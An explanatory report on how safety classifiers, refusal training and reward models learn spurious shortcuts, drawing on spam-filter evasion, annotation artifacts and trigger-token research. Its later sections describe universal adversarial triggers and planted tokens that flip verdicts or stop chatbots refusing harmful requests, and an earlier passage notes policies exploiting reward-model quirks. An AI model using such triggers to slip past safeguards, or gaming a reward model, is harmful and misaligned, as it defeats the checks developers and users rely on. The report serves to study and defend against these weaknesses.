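# Learned shortcuts as security weaknesses in safety classifiers, refusal training and reward models

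## What a learned prior is and when it becomes a security weakness

To keep AI systems safe, developers train models to flag dangerous requests, chatbots to decline them, and other models to grade the chatbots' answers. All of these models learn from examples, and they also pick up patterns that the people who collected the examples didn't intend to teach. If the harmless messages in a dataset tend to be polite, a model can learn to treat politeness as a sign that a message is harmless. Anyone who discovers this can try to exploit it by wording a harmful request politely.

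Psychologists found the same problem in Hans, a horse that the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1911), Oskar Pfungst reported later controlled tests, including a series of 102 trials in which Hans wore large blinders. Hans got 89% right in the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, but only two right in the 35 where he certainly could not. In the other 11, nobody could be sure what he had seen. Hans also did no better than chance when the questioner didn't know the answer.

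Hans was responding to the questioner's unintentional movements. He began tapping when people leaned forward a little to watch his hoof after asking a question, and stopped when they gave a slight upward jerk of the head at the right number. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. All 26 trials of this kind had the same result. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without having asked anything. Pfungst wrote that "anyone who possessed the knowledge of the proper signs could thereby gain control" of the horse's answers.

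Four terms describe what happened with Hans and also apply to AI. A *cue* is the observable thing the learner responds to, such as a jerk of the head for Hans, or a word, phrase, format or position for a text classifier. A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the data but does not determine it, such as the questioner's posture, which does not affect the sum of 3 and 4. A *learned prior* is the expectation, absorbed from training data, that a certain cue goes with a certain label or score. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as Hans's "stop when the head goes up", that works on data like the training data but does not track what the designers meant to measure.

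*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts in nearly the same way, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Neural networks readily adopt shortcuts, often because they are easier to learn than the intended rule. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The background is spurious for recognising the bird but relevant for recognising its habitat. Likewise, a swear word is spurious for a classifier that detects dangerous instructions but relevant for one that detects rude language.

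In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability assigned before looking at the evidence. For a spam filter, that is the share of all incoming mail that is spam. This report uses the term "learned prior" more loosely, to also include what a model has learned to expect when it sees a particular cue, which a statistician would treat as part of the likelihoods.

An attacker can plant a correlation by slipping examples that contain a secret trigger into the training data. Steinmann and colleagues treat such backdoors as a kind of shortcut. Shortcuts can also arise without an attacker. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain plenty of coincidences for a model to pick up.

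### Three systems that learn such expectations

A *safety classifier*, or guard model, is a separate model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or harmless, often by producing a score that the operator compares with a threshold. The company running a chatbot relies on it to stop misuse, and ordinary users rely on it not to interfere with legitimate requests. Anthropic explains on its support pages that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and that a flagged request may go to a less capable model. This screening happens before the prompt reaches Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), so a mistake by the classifier matters even when Fable 5 would have understood the request.

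In *refusal training*, developers fine-tune the chatbot itself on requests paired with suitable responses, including refusals, until it declines requests similar to those refused in the examples. The same weights produce both answers and refusals, so there is no separate verdict to inspect. Developers rely on refusal training most when no guard model screens requests, for instance when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine. Users notice it mainly through *over-refusal*, when the chatbot declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

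A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, with higher scores for better responses. Developers train it on preferences, such as choices made by people or another AI model between two answers to the same prompt. Users never interact with it directly. The developer uses its scores in a further round of training, in which an algorithm adjusts a language model (the *policy*) so that its responses score higher. The policy therefore learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

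### An early case: spam filters

Spam filters ran into this trouble two decades before chatbots did. The most popular kind in the early 2000s, naive Bayes, compares how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, and adds the pieces up. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score as a sum of logarithms:

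score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The term before the Σ is the prior in the strict Bayesian sense. Each term after it is the weight of one word, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message.

Suppose a spam filter has a threshold of zero, and a message advertising pills scores +3.0. Scores are in natural logarithms, so the odds that the message is spam are about 20 to 1. The sender then adds five ordinary words with a weight of -0.8 each, meaning each is about 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. This lowers the total to -1.0, an estimated 27% chance of spam, and the filter lets the message through even though it still advertises the same pills. The weights are correct, since those words really are more common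 in legitimate mail, but the filter treats words the sender chose to add as if they had occurred naturally.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a naive Bayes spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages at first, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. When the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words in each message with synonyms, the filter missed 408. It wrongly blocked two legitimate messages both before and after the attacks, so an operator who watched only for complaints about lost mail would not have noticed them.

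Their remedy was a filter that accounts for manipulation. For each message that looks legitimate, it estimates the probability that a spammer would have disguised another message to look like it. When spam contained the added words, this filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, about as good as the ordinary filter on unaltered mail. Lowd and Meek thought the assumptions unrealistic because the simulated spammer knows everything about the original filter and nothing about the adjustment. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. Words that spammers overused stopped making a message look legitimate, so spammers dropped them, and the words then regained that effect.

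Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users to compare naive Bayes with a maximum-entropy filter, which has the same form but fits its weights by logistic regression. They counted how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public text, without access to the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
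| Send test messages and see the verdicts | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum-entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam. But it was much easier to fool for anyone who could probe it, because it placed very large weights on some words. Accuracy on ordinary data is evidently a poor guide to how well a classifier resists manipulation. However, finding the shortest word lists took more than 60,000 test messages on average. Adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, because spammers had already been padding their mail with them.

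Retraining on disguised spam restored both filters to roughly their original performance, even against word lists that had cut the spam they blocked by 87% and 99.9%. Lowd and Meek knew of no other remedy, and this one depends on the defender retraining faster than spammers find new words.

### When a cue becomes exploitable

These results suggest that **any cue, whether in a spam filter or a reward model, is exploitable if it is easy to change and changing it moves the score without changing the harm or quality.** Ordinary words in a spam message meet all of these conditions. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a cue that does not, a link to malicious software, which moves the score but which the sender cannot remove without defeating the purpose of the message. Similarly, deleting the dangerous instructions from a text lowers a safety classifier's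 score but does not exploit the classifier, because it also reduces the danger.

"Strategic Classification" gave its name to the field that studies what happens to a useful cue when people start choosing their inputs to influence the result. Its first example is school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with success at school, so a model trained on past pupils would predict better by using it. Once parents know this, they can buy books without reading them. The correlation in the old records was real, but it came from households that had not bought books to influence admissions.

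In Hardt and colleagues' model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which returns +1 for acceptance and -1 for rejection. A player called Contestant holds an input *x* and may change it to *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*. Contestant picks the *y* that maximises *f(y) - c(x, y)*. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes its input whenever some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. Jury scores when its verdict on the changed input matches the truth about the original. When each state has its own cost, as a shelf holding a given number of books does, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets Jury arbitrarily close to the best possible result. For general cost functions the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. They argue that keeping the classifier secret is not a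 robust solution, because outsiders can often learn about it from its verdicts, as Lowd and Meek did with their test messages.

This differs from ordinary *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Email topics drift over the years regardless of the filter, but spammers change their messages in response to it. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for coping with drift don't account for this response.

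How easy a feature is to change matters as much as its weight. For classifiers that add up weighted features, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that people do best by changing whichever feature raises their score most per unit of effort. A cue with a modest weight can therefore be the weakest point of a system if it takes almost no effort to change, and many cues in text can be changed with a few keystrokes.

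The condition about harm or quality is the hardest to check. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes *gaming*, which changes the prediction but not the true label, from *improvement*, which changes both. Suppose a software company scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. They have improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but have gamed the system if good engineers merely tend to contribute. A correlation in the company's records is compatible with either explanation, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which. A reward model that favours long answers raises the same difficulty, since the extra length may be useful detail or padding,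 and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

A reward model can be exploited without an attacker. The training algorithm tries many responses and reinforces those that score well, so it will find easy ways to get a high score even if nobody intends it to.

### The two directions of error

A safety system can pass harmful content (a false negative) or block harmless content (a false positive). The sender of the harmful content benefits from a false negative, and other people are usually harmed. False positives mostly waste users' time, but some people can benefit from them too. Someone who can insert an alarming cue into another person's document may get that document blocked, and a competitor may gain the frustrated customers. In a reward model, the equivalent errors are a high score for a bad answer and a low score for a good one.

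Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Dalvi and colleagues treated losing legitimate mail as far worse than missing spam, and tried penalties for it that were 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large. Moving from the lowest penalty to the highest increased the number of missed spam messages from 94 to 165, before spammers had disguised any messages.

Anthropic has recently tended to accept more false positives in the areas that worry it most. *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* (2026) explains that the company began with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to hold the model back while it refined the safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives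 as the company adapts its classifiers to new threats.

The security specialist Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to trigger Fable's safeguards, which seemed to him to rely on keywords, according to a Ukrainian article by Dmytro Syzov (2026). This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement. But if a classifier does take the shortcut of judging by vocabulary, it will flag a harmless question full of alarming words and pass a harmful one in bland language. No threshold can fix both errors, because the harmless question scores higher than the harmful one.

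## How training turns coincidences in data into decision rules

Shortcuts start in the data. The people who write and label examples have habits that leave patterns unrelated to the task. Training strengthens the model's reliance on whatever predicts the labels, and some predictive features are much easier to learn than others.

Researchers learned much of this by studying natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Answering correctly should require reading both sentences.

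### Patterns that annotators leave behind

For the large dataset SNLI, paid online workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences about each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict these labels from the workers' sentences, without the captions. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing.

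The workers had found quick ways to write the sentences. They often contradicted a caption by adding a negation, so words like "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which is incompatible with most activities, and "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Workers often wrote true sentences by deleting words from the caption. In SNLI, 8.8% of the true sentences consisted entirely of words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. Neutral sentences often had an added purpose or reason, which made them longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample answers also used general words like "animals" and added a purpose.

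Gururangan and colleagues then tested three systems that did see the captions. The best one scored 93% on the SNLI examples that the caption-blind classifier had answered correctly, but only 73% on those the classifier had got wrong. Since 73% is still far above chance, the system was using the captions too, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability at inference.

Such patterns, called *annotation artifacts*, are common. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the hypothesis, without the premise, did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. These artifacts depend heavily on how people collect the data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset of examples collected to be hard for existing models, and models given only the hypothesis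 did poorly on it.

Coincidences in data can come from sources other than annotators. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token that one hospital placed on its scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so this worked reasonably well until the detector was used on scans from new hospitals.

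### Why training keeps these patterns

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use a simple case to show that the loss does not distinguish intended features from other predictive ones. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The label *y* is +1 or -1. The usefulness of a feature is its average agreement with the label:

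usefulness of *f* = E[*y* · *f(x)*]

A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and has the loss

loss = -E[*y* · (*b* + Σ *w* · *f(x)*)]

Increasing a feature's weight by one reduces the loss by that feature's usefulness. Suppose half of the requests in a dataset are harmful. A feature that reflects the meaning of a request agrees with the label 90% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8. Another feature records only whether the request is rude and agrees with the label 80% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.6. Training increases both weights, and the weight for rudeness grows three quarters as fast as the weight for meaning.

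The loss also does little to correct a rule that is nearly always right. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that language models were relying on the rule that a premise implies any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. The rule fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply that the doctor paid the actor. But in MultiNLI's training data, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle those examples with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the first.

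To find out, they built a test set called HANS with 30,000 sentence pairs. In half, this assumption or one of two narrower versions gave the right answer, and in the other half the wrong one. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the best language models. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test, where BERT scored 84%. On HANS, they were almost always right when the assumption held. When it failed, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%. Linguists scored 97% on a sample. Online workers scored 76%, but did equally well on both halves.

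McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples of the same kinds to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Most of the models did very well on HANS after this change, so they had been capable of learning a better rule. Architecture also mattered. Even before the change, a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure had done better than two others on some of the difficult cases.

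In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues collected such findings from language, vision and other fields. They divide the rules a model could learn into nested groups. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new data from the same source, and fewer still work when the data changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Shortcuts fall in the second group but not the third. In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network used location, although it could have used shape, or size, since the moons were smaller. When the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. Testing it on new images with the usual layout would not have revealed the problem.

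### Why the easiest feature often wins

One explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that separates the classes with one straight cut is simpler than one that needs four.

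In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Every image in one class had a zero and a car, and every image in the other had a one and a truck. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy by using only the digits. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their accuracy, although one of these networks could get 95.4% from the photographs alone. In a second experiment, on artificial data, a simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. Networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 95%. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and got 100%.

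Shah and colleagues also prove that a small network trained on one such dataset will rely almost entirely on the simple feature. They only hypothesize that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define. They give a general definition of simplicity bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

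But models also use spurious features when the intended feature is just as simple and more accurate. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, find two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skews. Their running example is a classifier that separates cows from camels, trained on photos where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

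A *geometric skew* arises because a classifier needs larger weights to separate many animals by shape than to separate a few, perhaps because a larger collection contains more odd-looking animals. Given enough time, the training method studied in the paper finds the smallest weights that separate all the examples by a fixed margin. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for most animals and adding just enough information about shape to classify the few cows on sand and camels on grass correctly.

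Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to separate only those exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to separate all the animals by shape. If the background is coded as +1 or -1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight *w* satisfies

1 - 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* - 1

For example, if *r* is 0.04, *w* is at least 0.6. Changing the background then moves the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to reverse the classification of the animals nearest the boundary, since their margin is 1. When *r* is close to 1, *w* must be close to 0.

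A *statistical skew* arises because training gives the background weight early and corrects this slowly. At first every example has about the same loss, so the early updates increase the background's weight in proportion to 2*p* - 1, where *p* is the share of animals on their usual background. This factor is 0.8 if *p* is 90% and zero if *p* is 50%. Later updates can correct the skew, but they get weaker as the loss falls. The background's relative influence shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so it takes about a million steps to fall to half of what it was after a thousand.

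To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with the opposite cue. They then repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new shapes to separate, so it creates no geometric skew, but the networks still came to rely more on the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, which matters in practice because different causes call for different remedies:

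| Cause | When a model relies on the cue | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | The cue is simpler than the intended feature, even if it is less accurate | Removing the cue from the data |
| Geometric skew | Few examples contradict the cue | Adding new and varied examples that contradict it |
| Statistical skew | Examples that fit the cue dominate early training | Balancing the data, even by repeating examples, or training for far longer |

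A safety dataset with few harmless requests that use alarming words could have both kinds of skew. Repeating those requests would correct only the statistical skew.

### Are shortcuts bugs or features?

Ilyas and colleagues argue against seeing every shortcut as a mistake that better training would prevent. They studied *adversarial examples*, images with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They argue that these images often exploit patterns that really do predict the label in new images, but that small changes can reverse. They call these patterns *non-robust features*. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as bugs, caused for instance by fitting quirks of a limited training set.

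"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which researchers made tiny changes to training images so that a standard classifier would put each one in a wrong class. They then labelled the images with those wrong classes, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". If the changes had exploited only bugs in the first classifier, a new classifier trained only on these images should have been useless on normal photographs. But when the wrong classes were random, its accuracy was 63.3% on normal photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. When all images of a given class got the same wrong label, so that every visible feature pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%. Training on the original images gave 95.3%.

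Separately trained models can learn the same fragile patterns, which helps explain why an attack designed for one model often works on another. A shortcut can also survive any number of tests on new data from the same source, because the pattern it relies on holds in that data too.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies, Goh (2019) pointed out that the tiny changes could contain faint traces of normal, robust features. He estimated that these traces explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the wrong labels were random. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team answered that the harder version rules out this explanation because its robust features point to the wrong labels.

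Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one classifier. These examples did not fool other models, and new models could not learn anything useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They explained that their point was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, and that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

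The debate has continued. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, because truly useful features should be enough to learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the blind spots of one set of weights. The original experiment still shows that some attacks exploit real patterns, but it does not establish how many.

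Eric Wallace trained classifiers on wrongly labelled images and found that they still learned something useful. Engstrom and colleagues explained that a mediocre classifier might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse in a field as a frog. A new model trained on its labels would learn the same association and correctly label some real frogs because of it. Developers can pass on shortcuts in the same way when they train a safety classifier or reward model on AI-written labels or preferences.

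### Sentence patterns in large language models

Early evidence came from image classifiers and fairly small language models. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a subtler shortcut in larger models. They studied *syntactic templates*, which are recurring sequences of word types such as adverb, verb, noun. Language models often repeat these templates, so model-written training text is likely to contain them. If questions about geography tend to follow one template, a model may learn to associate that template with geography. In one example, a model that correctly placed Paris in France gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar structure but no meaning.

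In a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues grouped facts derived from Wikipedia by subject, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book. They wrote each subject's facts in its own template, with wording that gave no hint of the subject. They then fine-tuned the openly available OLMo-2 language models on 21,606 of these examples. The models had to complete facts in the subject's usual template and in one borrowed from another subject. The table gives the share of correct answers for the versions trained to follow instructions, first with the usual template and then with the borrowed one.

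| Change to the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words of the same types | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Same meaning, different template | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

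Reversing the meaning of key words in the usual template made almost no difference. A borrowed template cut the models' accuracy by about half, which would be unlikely if they had ignored the wording and only remembered which names go together. Accuracy also collapsed when random words filled the template, so the models needed something close to a normal sentence as well as the template.

Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that puts many different tasks into fixed templates. When they replaced words with synonyms in a task about the sentiment of short texts, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy was 0.85 with templates that counted as familiar and 0.48 with the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

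These results are weaker evidence than the controlled test. Shaib and colleagues could confirm training on these tasks only for OLMo-2, and they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They also counted a template as familiar only if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close variation, so this sorting may account for part of the drop. Shaib and colleagues also found that associations between templates and subjects can weaken refusal training.

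### Does scale help?

Larger models in the controlled test handled new wording better, as long as it didn't use another subject's template. For paraphrases of the usual prompts, accuracy rose from 0.53 in the smallest model to 0.84 in the largest. But the drop in accuracy from switching to another subject's template also grew, from 0.09 to 0.34. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction training removed the shortcut.

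Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, reach a similar conclusion about planted cues. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, on models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. In one test, a normal model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 texts to the first of two classes. After fine-tuning on data where a single irrelevant token always accompanied that class, the model assigned 24,686 texts to it when they contained the token. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. Adding more trainable weights made models rely more on a single planted token, but generally helped when planted tokens made up a tenth of each affected text.

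A token that perfectly predicts the label is an extreme case, since using any other feature would barely improve a model's fit to the training data. But the results fit with what Shah and colleagues found earlier, that even wide networks ignored complex features. More capacity allows a model to learn the intended rule, but it doesn't make that rule lower the training loss any more than the shortcut does.

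The controlled experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, and Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A reasoning model might detect that a question makes no sense even if its first guess comes from the template, but it is not yet known whether this happens reliably.

### Spurious for whom?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the model's task, as with the bird photographs, and on the data the model will meet in use. Nagarajan and colleagues start with a set of possible data distributions and find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across them. They call the features this classifier uses *invariant* and all others spurious. If a cow classifier will only see farms where cows stand on grass, the background may be a good feature, but it becomes spurious if the classifier may also see cows on beaches, even if the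 training photos are the same.

Gururangan and colleagues make a related point about annotation artifacts. The individual examples, such as one stating that a dog is an animal, are correct, but the dataset as a whole contains too many examples of certain kinds. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would not help, because the word would then indicate the other two labels.

Statistics alone cannot identify a spurious cue. Mateos Salles and colleagues call a token spurious if seeing it leaves much less uncertainty about the label than seeing other tokens does. By that definition, "superb" could be spurious in a film review, even though it is good evidence that the reviewer liked the film. The researchers acknowledge that some of these associations are meaningful. The statistical tests for artifacts discussed later in this report also cannot separate meaningful associations from spurious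 ones.

The hardest cues to classify are those that are partly informative. Suppose that 1% of requests to a chatbot are harmful, and that a certain alarming word appears in 30% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The word is valuable evidence, since it raises the chance that a request is harmful from 1% to 23%, but if a classifier blocks every request containing it, about three quarters of the blocked requests will be harmless.

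Now suppose that people with harmful aims learn to avoid the word, until it appears in only 1% of their requests too. The word then carries no information about whether a request is harmful. It was a spurious feature all along only if the designers meant the classifier to work for this second group of users. Even then, they may want to keep it. As Nagarajan and colleagues note, a spurious feature can supply information that the intended features lack, so a classifier that detects harm imperfectly may become less accurate on ordinary requests without the word.

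## Single tokens and short phrases that change a verdict

A *trigger token* is a token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) or short string that shifts a model's output across many inputs. Some triggers can change the model's verdict on almost any input. A trigger can be nonsense, a single symbol or a meaningful phrase such as a refusal. Once someone finds one, others can copy it into their own text without knowing anything about the model.

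Classifiers that add up one weight per word, like the early spam filters, offer the simplest explanation. If a text has score *s* and a token has weight *w*, adding the token gives

new score = *s* + *w*

no matter what else the text contains. Suppose such a classifier flags every prompt that scores above 0, and the harmful prompts have scores evenly spread between 0 and 5. Adding a token with a weight of -1 gets a fifth of them past the classifier, and a token with a weight of -4 gets four fifths past.

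In a deep network, the push varies from text to text, because each token's effect depends on the tokens around it. The network represents every token as a list of numbers, called a vector. For small changes, the effect of replacing one token with another is roughly

change in score ≈ (new vector - old vector) · *g*

where *g*, the gradient, measures how the score of that particular text responds to each number in the vector. If the gradients of many texts point in similar directions, one token can push all of those texts the same way. If they point in very different directions, a token that lowers some scores will raise others. Shortcuts make the gradients more alike. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction, for example, will react to an added negation in much the same way whatever the sentences are about.

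According to *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a language model that gives yes-or-no verdicts reaches them through a shallow linear readout of its internal state, and a few tokens can push that state across the decision boundary.

People either find triggers in a normally trained model, plant them through its training data, or leave them in the data by accident.

### Triggers found in normally trained models

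Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for triggers that work on a whole dataset. They chose a target label and searched for the tokens that gave the lowest average loss for that label when added to every text. An ordinary attack optimizes for one text at a time.

A test on film reviews excluded words that express an opinion, since those would be real evidence about the review. One other word still cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 46%, three words cut it to 29%, and ten cut it to 13%.

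The results for natural language inference were more extreme. Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of each hypothesis in the SNLI dataset. They used two models to find five words for each correct label, then tested the words on those models and a third.

| Correct label | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89–91% | 0–2% |
| Neutral | 80–85% | 1–29% |
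| Contradiction | 85–86% | 61–80% |

Many of the most effective words were negations and words about sleeping, which Gururangan and colleagues had already identified as artifacts of how workers wrote the sentences. One negation made a model label 99.4% of the entailment examples as contradictions, and it also had the strongest statistical association with contradiction in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues then took words with strong associations straight from the data. Three of these cut one model's accuracy on entailment examples to between 1% and 4%. Someone who has the training data may therefore be able to find triggers without access to the model.

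Triggers rarely made a model predict entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because the shortcut for entailment is word overlap, which McCoy and colleagues studied, and no fixed word can increase the overlap in every example. A universal trigger needs a shortcut that responds to the same cue in every input, so a model can resist such triggers and still rely on a shortcut that compares two parts of the input.

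Word associations explained much less in reading comprehension, where a model answers questions by selecting a passage from a text. The triggers contained an answer the researchers had chosen, surrounded by other tokens, and they made one model select that answer for nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. Some of the tokens never appeared near correct answers in the data, and triggers built from the tokens most associated with each type of question worked little better than the chosen answer alone. But when the researchers reduced each question to its question word, the original triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time. The model had evidently learned to select text that resembled the right type of answer, such as a name for "who", while making too little use of the rest of the question.

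Defenders can use the same kind of search to look for shortcuts they don't know about, or they can score every token. They cannot count on triggers looking odd, because *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that people found natural.

### Do triggers work on other models?

Wallace and colleagues found that triggers transferred to other models in every task they tried. A nonsensical string that made a small version of GPT-2 write racist text also worked on a version three times as large. But the models for each task had learned from the same data, so they had probably picked up many of the same shortcuts. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) also found that some triggers transfer easily.

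In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that triggers made for one chatbot could stop other chatbots, including commercial ones, from refusing harmful requests. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this claim on 13 open models by measuring how much a trigger increased the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The results varied widely, and three of the models showed no average increase from triggers made for other models. Triggers made for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot failed even on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

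The six models given preference-based safety training were much harder to manipulate than those trained only to imitate example responses. Even triggers made specifically for the larger Llama 2 chatbot increased its harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Some imitation-trained models had looked safe in ordinary tests, and one had answered only 2% of harmful requests. This comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the models also differed in developer and training data.

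Meade and colleagues used only one search method and don't claim that transferable triggers are impossible. They reproduced the earlier transfer to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their results show that neither attackers nor defenders can assume they know whether a trigger found on one model will work on another.

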